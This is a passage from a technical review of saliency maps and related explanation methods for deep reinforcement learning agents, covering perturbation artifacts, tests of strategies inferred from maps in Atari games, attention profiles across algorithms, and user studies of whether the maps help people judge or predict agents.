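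The post-softmax score compares the chosen action with all its rivals together, so it does not show which rival's Q-value a feature lowered. The example could include a third feature, perhaps an enemy approaching from behind, whose removal raises the Q-value of stay from 0 to 2 and does not change those of left and right. Removing either feature 2 or feature 3 alone then lowers the post-softmax score of left by 0.24. SARFA also gives the two features similar scores, 0.36 and 0.39, even though feature 2 is the reason the agent preferred left to right and feature 3 has no effect on that preference.

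As at Pac-Man's corner, subtracting one action's Q-value from another's separates features 2 and 3. The Q-value for left is 1 higher than for right. Removing feature 2 eliminates this gap, while removing feature 3 leaves it unchanged. The Q-value for left is 2 higher than for stay, and this gap falls to 1 without feature 2 and to 0 without feature 3. Feature 1 scores 0 in both comparisons, so subtraction also removes the shared state-value, and it avoids the softmax's trouble with very small or very large gaps.

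Researchers who study classifiers have proposed the same remedy. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the difference between the logits of a target class and a named rival to concepts, and the sign of each concept's score shows which class it favours. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports the simpler step of computing gradients after the softmax. The review reimplemented a method that does this, corrected parts of it, and found that the method also gave good results on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

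This complaint is about the habit of explaining one output at a time, and any earlier method that can explain a single output can also explain the difference between two. Someone still has to choose which other action to compare against. A Seaquest agent has 18 actions, which gives 17 possible comparisons in each frame, and with gaps as small as 0.04 the runner-up may change from one frame to the next. Another option is to draw a separate map for each leading action, as Puri and colleagues did for the three best moves in a chess position. Their map for a queen move highlighted a pawn that the move protects, and their maps for the other two moves did not.

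### Frames that the game could never produce

Perturbation methods depend on how the network responds to an edited frame. Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why this is a problem. The game maintains a state, including the position of every object, that players normally can't access directly. A fixed procedure draws the pixels from that state. The network turns the pixels into logits, which determine an action, and the action affects the next state.

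If an experimenter moves a ghost in the game state, the game draws a new picture. A saliency method instead changes the pixels after the game has drawn them, leaving the state unchanged. The resulting picture may not match any state the game can be in, and nothing in training determined what the network should output for it.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes:

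| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise that people cannot notice but that changes the output |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

The same intervention can preserve one concept and change another. Mirroring a symmetrical maze with everything in it preserves the distance between Pac-Man and a ghost, but a ghost that was to the east is now to the west. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally changes something else that matters. For example, moving Pac-Man to test the effect of one ghost's distance also changes the distances to the other ghosts and to every pellet.

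Saliency methods mostly produce distortions, such as a blurred ghost. The example in the table is the kind of noise that attackers use to fool image networks. A large change in the output is therefore hard to interpret, because the network may rely on the ghost or may just respond erratically to blurred patches.

Some edited frames are still possible game states. On the grid of zeros and ones that Chen and colleagues used for Pac-Man, erasing one pellet produces the input the agent would receive if Pac-Man had already eaten it, but erasing a wall square opens a passage that never existed in training. Puri and colleagues give two examples of invalid states, chess without a king and Pong without a paddle. They did not allow kings to be removed, and left a general solution to future work.

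Methods that change the whole input at once produce the inputs least like those in the game. On the Pac-Man grid, an all-zero baseline has no walls, food, ghosts or Pac-Man. Halfway along the line that integrated gradients follows from this baseline to the real input, the entry for every wall and ghost is 0.5. For SmoothGrad, Chen and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.15 (a standard deviation of about 0.39) to entries that are always 0 or 1 in play.

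They contrast their all-zero grid with image classification, where zeros at least mean a black image. This difference is smaller when the input is a screen image, because Huber and colleagues can treat blacking out an object on a mostly black background as deleting it. But the agent then sees empty space where an alien was, which may be a reason to act, rather than lacking information about that part of the screen. Blurring is meant to avoid this, but an agent trained only on sharp frames has had no chance to learn that a blur means an uncertain position.

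Classifiers lack a neutral baseline too. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a standard classifier assigned some of eight common baseline images to a class with high confidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches flipped the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy".

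Choosing a better output cannot fix this, because a softmax over meaningless Q-values gives meaningless probabilities. Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the outputs by fitting a small linear layer on top of the unchanged network's logits, so that the predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. For an agent with four actions, this layer would have only 20 parameters. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, but those results do not show how well it would work on agents, because the layer is fitted to keep the answer the same after masking, and an agent often should change its move when a ghost disappears.

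Another remedy is to avoid artificial frames. To hide a feature, the method averages the policy's output over states that the agent visits and that match the features still visible. *ReShap* (2026) takes this approach because blanking out features can produce states unlike any in training, which makes the attributions unreliable. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also prefers it, arguing that a policy's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted.

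Averaging over matching states can give a score to a feature that the policy never uses, because that feature tends to appear together with a used one. If the method instead mixes feature values as though they were independent, an unused feature always scores 0. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* argues that trained networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so this difference would seldom matter. Averaging over matching states is also difficult on Atari screens, where few visited frames will match each other in all but one region, so the method has to estimate the average with a further model.

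Unfamiliar inputs are a worse problem for agents than for classifiers because an agent's own choices determine which frames it receives. A skilled agent may rarely or never encounter some positions that the rules allow. Editing the game state instead of the pixels ensures that the game could produce the resulting frame, but the agent may still have no experience of it.

### Actions belong to sequences

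A DQN that receives four stacked frames has no other memory, so those frames contain every immediate cause of its move. But a reward 100 steps away can still affect a Q-value, even if its source is not on the screen yet. For example, when Ms. Pac-Man eats the last pellet, a new maze full of pellets appears. A well-trained network's Q-values near the end of a maze may include some of that future reward. Integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between two outputs, would credit that reward to whatever is on the screen now. The attribution map would be accurate about the network, but a reader could easily conclude that the last few pellets were unusually valuable in themselves.

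Sometimes the cause of an agent's behaviour lies in how the researchers set up the training. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Ms. Pac-Man agents, which played poorly, did not track the ghosts. The maps prompted them to inspect the rewards, and they saw that an agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. They concluded that rewards in the game were too sparse for the agent to learn that ghosts are dangerous. The frames themselves did not contain this explanation. A classifier's mistakes can also have a cause outside the image, such as mislabelled training pictures. Reinforcement learning differs in that a move changes the later inputs and its reward may arrive long afterwards.

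Explaining a different output solves only part of this problem. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a feature's influence on the agent's choice of action from its contribution to the expected return. An attribution map of the critic's output comes closer to explaining the return, but that output is only a prediction of the return.

Memory adds a difficulty for any network with a recurrent layer, including video classifiers. Greydanus and colleagues blur the current frame but leave unchanged the 256 numbers that their agents hold in memory. In Pong, their maps showed little influence from the ball while it approached the agent's paddle. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability, since the ball and the opponent move deterministically and the agent barely needs to watch them. But the same map could also appear if the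 agent had stored the ball's path in memory, because blurring the latest frame would then change little even if the whole move depended on the ball.

In a preliminary test of memory itself, they shrank the stored numbers by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while in Space Invaders the pattern was less clear. As they acknowledge, the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the peak does not establish that the agent was relying on its memory. Memory also complicates interventions on the game state. Atrey and colleagues tested only agents without a recurrent layer and warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which can carry traces of one altered scene into the next.

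## Do claims read off saliency maps hold when the game is changed?

Researchers have often used saliency maps to infer an agent's strategy, for instance that it aims at particular targets or watches for nearby enemies. An experimenter can test such an inference by changing the relevant part of the game and observing the agent. Tests published since 2019 have undermined several inferences that looked convincing on the maps. Simpler claims, such as that one group of agents relies on an object more than another group, have fared better in such tests.

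### Strategies inferred from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues trained A3C agents that beat human scores on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They then watched three episodes of the agents' play, each 2,000 frames long, with the saliency maps drawn over the video.

The Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the computer opponent could not return. From watching the play alone, the researchers thought the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The saliency maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle before the shot, and only the ball after it. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this particular opponent, and that its play was not robust.

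In Space Invaders, the researchers could not tell from watching the agent play whether it was spraying shots at dense groups of aliens or targeting single ones. In the saliency videos, one alien lit up on the actor's map and then on the critic's map before the agent shot it, and the researchers interpreted this as aiming. The maps of half-trained agents were brightest on the shield in front of the ship, so the researchers inferred that these agents fired without aiming.

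In Breakout, they expected possible tunnel locations to be bright from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map lit up on the far left of the wall within 20 frames and stayed bright there for the next 70. They described this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters and leaves within a single frame.

These accounts fit the maps, but so do others. An alien might light up because it is in the line of fire, whether or not the agent has singled it out, and the critic's map might then light up because a reward is due. Greydanus and colleagues did not move an alien or a tunnel to test which account is right.

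### A planted cue

They did run one experiment in which they knew the right answer in advance. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode the action a strong expert agent considered most probable, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. An agent could do this by reading the hint and ignoring the game. A control group saw hint pixels with random values, so it had to learn from the game itself.

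After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed in all three games, with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that could use them. In a survey, seeing the maps changed many students' opinions.

Most saliency maps can't be checked, because nobody knows what the network really uses. Here the experimenters had planted the cue themselves, so they could check the map against it. The control group also rules out the possibility that the blur method highlights any small, sharp pixels, because both groups had such pixels on their screens.

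However, the cue was easy to find because it stayed in one place, away from the moving objects, and directly indicated the action. Finding it also required only identifying the right location. The stories about aiming and tunnelling are stronger claims, because they include what the agent is using an object for.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers had tested such claims. Of 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, all of which assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas. Forty of the claims also offered an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the 46 claims, about Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and tested none of them.

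Two of the three tested claims came from a 2019 paper by Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of Space Invaders ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. The researchers who made this claim let the agent play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

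Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that this is false. They recommend stating which objects are bright on the saliency map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result, so an experimenter knows what to change and what to measure.

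### Moving bricks, scores and enemies

They then tested three hypotheses of their own, formed by watching episodes with saliency maps. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and Amidar and used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games, to change the game state instead of the pixels. They repeated each study with gradient maps, blur maps and object masking.

The first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and moves its paddle to send the ball there. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally bright in the saliency map when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, it dimmed when the wall moved left and brightened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, nor did mirroring the whole scene. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels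 in general.

Atrey and colleagues measured only the saliency maps and do not report whether the agent sent the ball into the tunnel after they moved the tunnel. The agent may aim at tunnels only where it usually digs them, which would be a narrower skill than the hypothesis describes.

The second study concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player's figure. The agent may have used the displayed score to tell where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the display, in four ways, and recorded the reward and the display's brightness in the maps over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

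All four changes affected the agent's reward, mostly because it died early. The brightness of the display followed almost the same course as in normal games. For each change, the researchers also correlated the difference in reward from a normal game with the difference in brightness:

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
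| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

A correlation of 0.286 means that one difference accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Early deaths may have inflated even this figure, because when an agent died, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set the brightness to zero, which pushed both measures away from the normal game at once. The paper's text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. With 1,000 steps, though, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant.

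Tampering with the score display damaged the agent's play, so the display does matter to this agent, as the saliency maps suggested. But the maps highlighted the display about as strongly when the agent played badly as when it played well. They could not show how the agent used the score, or that a false score would get it killed.

The third hypothesis was that the Amidar agent identifies nearby enemies and avoids them, because enemies seemed brighter when they were close. Atrey and colleagues first tested this with 1,000 frames of normal play. With object masking, three of the five enemies showed no significant relation between distance and brightness, one was brighter when close (a correlation of −0.275), and one was slightly brighter when far away (0.119). When they then moved the enemies closer to the player or farther away, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none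 was significant.

In the blur maps, which are in the paper's appendix, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close during normal play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was significant. Atrey and colleagues count this as a lack of correlation. But a viewer could have noticed a real pattern in the blur videos and still been wrong about its cause, because an enemy's distance in normal play is related to other things, such as the stage of the game and the player's position in the maze.

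An enemy's distance is also only a rough measure of danger. A nearby enemy that is moving away may not matter, so an agent that avoids enemies well might not produce the expected pattern.

The studies cover two games and agents trained by a single algorithm. Unlike the agents of Greydanus and colleagues, these had no memory layer, so the results do not directly refute the earlier claims about Breakout. They do show that a convincing pattern on a saliency map can be misinterpreted. Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use saliency maps to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

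### A Pong opponent that stands still

A later finding about Pong shows how a saliency map can highlight all the right objects and still mislead. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose their moves with a decision tree, a series of human-readable yes-or-no tests on quantities such as the distance between two objects. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

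This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is.

They then tested ordinary neural-network agents that had learned Pong from the screen. The saliency maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important. A viewer would probably assume that the agent was watching its opponent to get the ball past it.

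The agents might have failed the invisible-opponent test only because they had never seen a Pong screen with one paddle. Freezing the opponent is a better test because both paddles stay visible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used a version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. They made this change by overwriting the console's memory while the original game was running.

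A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. With the frozen opponent, PPO agents' scores fell from 18 to −15 and DQN agents' scores from 19 to −15. Three variants of DQN also went from winning to losing. Only agents trained with IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic method, still won, though their score fell from 9 to 6.

The change doesn't make the game harder for someone who watches the ball. Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play 15 Atari games, each in its original and one altered version, and average human scores were higher in the altered version of 13 games. Delfosse and colleagues also showed that an agent doesn't need to see its opponent. When they removed the opponent from the inputs of their decision-tree agents and retrained them, the agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

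Greydanus and colleagues had suspected that their Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent because it had learned a fixed series of moves. The later agents were overfitted to their opponent, but in a different way. They trained with sticky actions, which make a memorised series unreliable, and they seem to have learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle instead. Either kind of agent would do badly against a different opponent, but a researcher would need to know which explanation was right to fix the problem.

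### From single maps to attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues tried to make claims from saliency maps easier to test. In work first released in November 2025 and since revised, they add up the saliency that falls on each object and average it over many frames. For an ordinary saliency map with score $S_p(x)$ at pixel $p$ of input $x$, the result for object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{p \in P_o(x)} S_p(x)$$

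where $X$ is the set of inputs and $P_o(x)$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object. If the bricks in Breakout receive 30 units of saliency on average, the ball 15 and the paddle 5, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The paper calls these shares the agent's attention profile. For its main results, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation and also weights the sums by the relevance of the hidden neurons.

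The researchers computed the profiles on the same 50 inputs throughout training, so any change in a profile must come from the network. These inputs came from games played by A2C agents, so the profiles of other agents might have been less accurate. When the researchers collected new inputs at each measurement in Breakout, the profiles differed at some points in training but ended up much the same.

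They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average. All the agents had the same network apart from the output layer. Early in Breakout training, saliency shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The algorithms then diverged, and by the end of training the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

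The profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The statistic used to measure this is 0 when agents trained by the same algorithm are no more alike than other agents, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The reported p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings.

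### Recolouring the bricks

If DQN agents depend more on the bricks, changing how the bricks look should hurt them more. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

which is 0 if the agent does as well as before and −1 if it scores nothing. They tested every agent after each million training steps, with ten episodes in each version of the game. For DQN and QR-DQN agents, $\Delta r$ approached −1 during training. For A2C and PPO agents, it stayed near 0.

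To check whether DQN agents do badly after any change to the picture, the researchers also recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

The researchers also investigated why the groups differ. DQN and QR-DQN keep a replay buffer, a store of past moves that is reused in training, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. The researchers suspected that the buffer gives rare but informative brick patterns more influence, so they trained more DQN agents with buffers of between 100 and one million moves. Bricks received about 25% of the saliency with small buffers and about 60% with large ones, and the agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, the saliency and the trouble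 with recoloured bricks changed together when the researchers varied the buffer size, which is stronger evidence than a difference between two algorithms.

The result may not apply to DQN agents in general. Blüml and colleagues also recoloured all the bricks in Breakout red, and their DQN agents scored 144, compared with 123 in the original game, a difference well within the margin of error. PPO agents were also unaffected, scoring 413 compared with 391. Of the five kinds of agent they tested besides DQN, only i-DQN, a variant that learns a chain of value functions, clearly got worse, falling from 259 to 103.

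The two studies used different colours and separately trained agents. The wall's top row is already red in the original game, so red may have been a milder change than the one Beylier and colleagues made. Their buffer experiment also shows that agents trained by the same algorithm can differ a lot in how much they depend on the bricks. Researchers therefore have to test a particular DQN agent to know whether it has this weakness.

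### Pong with two balls

Beylier and colleagues also built their own version of Pong to test whether rewards shape the profiles. One group of 50 A2C agents played with the usual ball and a second ball that earned no reward. In another group of 50, each agent still earned the usual points from the first ball, but also gained a point whenever it hit the second ball and lost one whenever it missed.

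Saliency was higher on the usual ball for agents in the first group and on the second ball for agents in the second group. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Agents trained with the balls' colours swapped showed the same saliency pattern, so colour did not explain it.

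Much of this result was predictable without a saliency map, because the second group earned an immediate reward for hitting the second ball, which they preferred. The first group is a better test because they had no reason to hit the second ball. It still received some of their saliency, and in the trials they sometimes went for it. The saliency profile showed a habit that a researcher could not have predicted from the rewards.

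A third experiment is less convincing. A simulated human arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The agents' saliency was mostly on their sense of the arm's position, with little on vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They trained other agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres at random, and these agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons. This shows that moving the buttons changes what an agent learns, but showing that the original agents had memorised the positions would require testing those same agents with the buttons moved.

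### Other saliency methods

A finding could also depend on the saliency method, so Beylier and colleagues repeated much of the work with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. All the methods showed that the bricks were especially important to DQN and QR-DQN agents, and all showed the same preferences between the two Pong balls, though less sharply than layer-wise relevance propagation did.

The exact shares varied by method. SmoothGrad placed more saliency than the other methods on the bricks for PPO and A2C agents, perhaps because its noisier maps spread saliency from the ball and the score display onto the wall. Someone using only SmoothGrad might have expected these agents to struggle with recoloured bricks, but they did not. In the custom Pong game, the three other methods also gave the agent's score display a larger share. For the button task, the researchers repeated the comparison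 only with plain gradients. The difference was in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

### Why the newer results do not contradict the older ones

Beylier and colleagues found that saliency predicted behaviour and Atrey and colleagues found that it was a poor guide to behaviour, but they tested different kinds of claim. Atrey and colleagues changed the scene and checked whether one agent's saliency maps changed as a particular strategy would imply. Beylier and colleagues gave different agents the same scenes and asked which agents depended more on an object.

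The second kind of claim is easier to get right. Averages over 50 inputs and several agents are less affected by a single odd frame, and comparing agents on the same inputs removes much of the saliency method's own bias. Beylier and colleagues found that doubling the size of the ball in their Pong game raised the ball's share of the saliency even before training, when the network had learned nothing. A large share for the bricks could therefore partly reflect how much of the screen they cover, but that area cannot explain why the same bricks receive 60% of the saliency in one group of agents and 20% in another.

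Beylier and colleagues also checked what the maps suggested by looking for changes in behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues had recommended. The Amidar score display would have passed the same check, because the maps highlighted it and changing it hurt the agent. The maps failed to show how the agent used the score, and the brick test does not show how an agent uses the bricks. A DQN agent might use them to decide where to send the ball, or it might have memorised what to do for particular patterns of bricks. Recolouring the bricks could disrupt either strategy.

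Beylier and colleagues ran a behavioural test in only one of the four Atari games, Breakout, so the differences they found in the other three are still untested. Their profiles also require someone to list the objects in advance and do not capture relations between objects, such as distances. In Pong, a profile could show that the opponent's paddle has a large share of the saliency, but not that the agent compares the heights of the two paddles, as the decision-tree agents did.

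## Do saliency maps help people judge or predict an agent?

Even specialists have misread saliency maps, as the experiments with Amidar and Pong showed. Researchers have also tested whether the maps help people who know little about machine learning. In these studies, most of them from 2018 to 2023, participants had to judge an agent, find its flaw, predict its next move, or solve a chess puzzle with a map as an aid. Maps that helped with one task often did not help with another.

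### Judging an agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which could read the right move from hint pixels at the top of the screen. The students watched the videos without saliency maps and then with them, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the agent without the hint rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). With the maps, five students still could not tell and eight chose the one with the hint.

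No separate group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may explain some of the change. But the students generally said they switched because the other agent attended to "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said that agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the normal score, one only for eating power pellets, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched five short clips of each agent. Some saw random clips, and others saw clips of important moments, which a program picked where the gap between the best and second-best Q-values was large. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, made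 with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf and received a bonus if they picked the better one. They also selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Better agent chosen | Average object score |
|---|---|---|---|
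| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important moments | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Guessing would find the better agent half the time. Without maps, choosing better clips significantly improved both people's choice of agent and their object score. Adding maps did not significantly improve either. When maps were added to random clips, the improvement in choosing an agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.062), and the object score halved. The researchers tested only for an improvement in that score (p = 0.965), so a test for a decrease would have given a p-value of about 0.035.

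The maps may have helped slightly more with people's written descriptions of the agents. Among participants who saw important moments, descriptions scored 2.13 on average with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mostly because more people with maps noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a similar result from its game of tanks and forts. Its 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Reward bars show a Q-value as a sum of separate forecasts, one for each type of reward $c$:

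$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Reward bars show the points an agent expects to gain or lose from different events, such as destroying enemy forts or damaging friendly ones. Participants who saw saliency maps described the agent somewhat better than those who did not (p = 0.086), and the difference was clearer for reward bars (p = 0.012). Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

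The two kinds of explanation also drew attention to different things. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when close to death had seen maps. All eight who noticed that the agent predicted penalties for attacking friends, though it never attacked them, had seen reward bars.

Ordinary viewers may not know how to read a saliency map. In the Pac-Man study, map viewers mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its highlighting was spread widely, which they took to mean that it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what mattered. The researchers also found that their maps hardly changed with the action being explained, so viewers could not have learned from them why an agent chose one direction over another.

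### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Pac-Man's next move in ten situations. Everyone watched a short clip that stopped just before the move. Half then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and half as object saliency maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

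This is a weak result for the maps, because the last map was for the move that people had to predict. However, the maps did not show the walls or make clear what each object was, so viewers lost some useful information. A fairer test would have placed the maps on top of the screenshots.

The groups differed more in individual situations. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets, and it continued down. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the saliency map group, 60% predicted down. The screenshot group did better in another situation.

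People who know a game's rules tend to predict that the agent will do what they would do themselves. When it does, their predictions are right even if they don't understand the agent or haven't seen a saliency map. Average accuracy can therefore be well above chance even if the explanation taught them nothing. The informative cases are those where a sensible player and the agent would act differently.

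The tank game contained several such cases. Participants made 14 predictions about which of four objects the agent would attack, and saw the explanation only after each prediction, so the study tested whether explanations of earlier moves helped them predict later ones. Accuracy varied greatly between situations and did not improve over time in any group.

In one situation, 77% of participants predicted wrongly when the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend. Many expected it to attack a tank because the tank was weak or threatened an ally. In four other situations, at least 75% of the participants who saw no explanation predicted correctly, which left little for an explanation to add. In three more situations, participants who saw both maps and reward bars did worst, and those who saw neither did best. Some of the participants who saw both had tried to consider everything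 they had seen, while the others applied a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest object.

People who watch an agent play can also credit it with skills it does not have. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an Amidar agent that seemed to hide until enemies had passed, which an observer could easily take for a tactic. But the agent was very brittle when the game differed from its training.

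### Solving a puzzle with a map

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, either with no saliency map or with one that explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a strong chess program. They measured how often and how quickly the players found the solution.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
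| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper describes maps made with the method of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but in its table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map. The table gives no margins of error. If the figures are right, a poor map is worse than none, perhaps because players spend time on the wrong pieces.

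The result for SARFA shows that its maps are good hints. Each map highlighted pieces involved in a move that Stockfish had already found. A chess teacher could give an equally good hint by circling those pieces, without knowing anything about Stockfish. The study therefore doesn't show whether players understood the program better or could predict its mistakes.

### Frames in which the agent would act differently

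A counterfactual frame is an altered picture of the game in which the agent would choose a different action. If the agent chooses $a$ in state $s$, the aim is to find the most similar state $s'$ in which it would choose a given alternative $a'$:

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s,s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

where $d$ measures how much the two frames differ. Suppose Pac-Man avoids the shortest route to a pellet on the right. A saliency map might highlight a ghost on that route. A counterfactual frame could show the same maze without the ghost, labelled "go right". The viewer then learns which alternative the ghost affected and what would have to change, neither of which brightness can show.

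Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained networks to draw counterfactual frames. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and another network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from them. Training pushes the encoder to make this prediction impossible. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Because the 16 numbers no longer reveal the action, changing the probabilities should change only the parts of the picture that matter for the action.

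A user study tested generated frames on 60 people with two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see its own ship. The two agents scored about equally, and people could not find the flawed one by watching. Half the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw the most similar real frames in which the agent had acted differently, taken from 25 million steps of play. The generated frames helped people identify the flawed agent more than the real frames or no explanation did.

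Each explanation also included a picture highlighting the differences between the two frames, much like a saliency map, and some of the benefit may have come from these highlights. As with the hint pixels, the flaw involved a single part of the screen, and viewers could find it by noticing that the ship rarely changed.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, used a simpler method and a harder test. They sorted frames by the action the agent took in them and trained a generator $G$ to turn frames of one group into frames of another, much as image programs turn horses into zebras. One part of the training rewards pictures that look like the real game, and another rewards pictures that a classifier assigns to the desired action. A third part penalises the generator if it cannot restore the original:

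$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1$$

This discourages it from changing anything irrelevant to the action.

Participants saw five frames for each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. They got a point for each agent if they identified the object that mattered most to it and no wrong ones. The average score was 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactual frames, 1.18 with counterfactual frames from the older method and 1.65 with those from the new method. Scores with the new method were significantly higher than scores without counterfactual frames (p = 0.001) and scores with the older method (p = 0.038).

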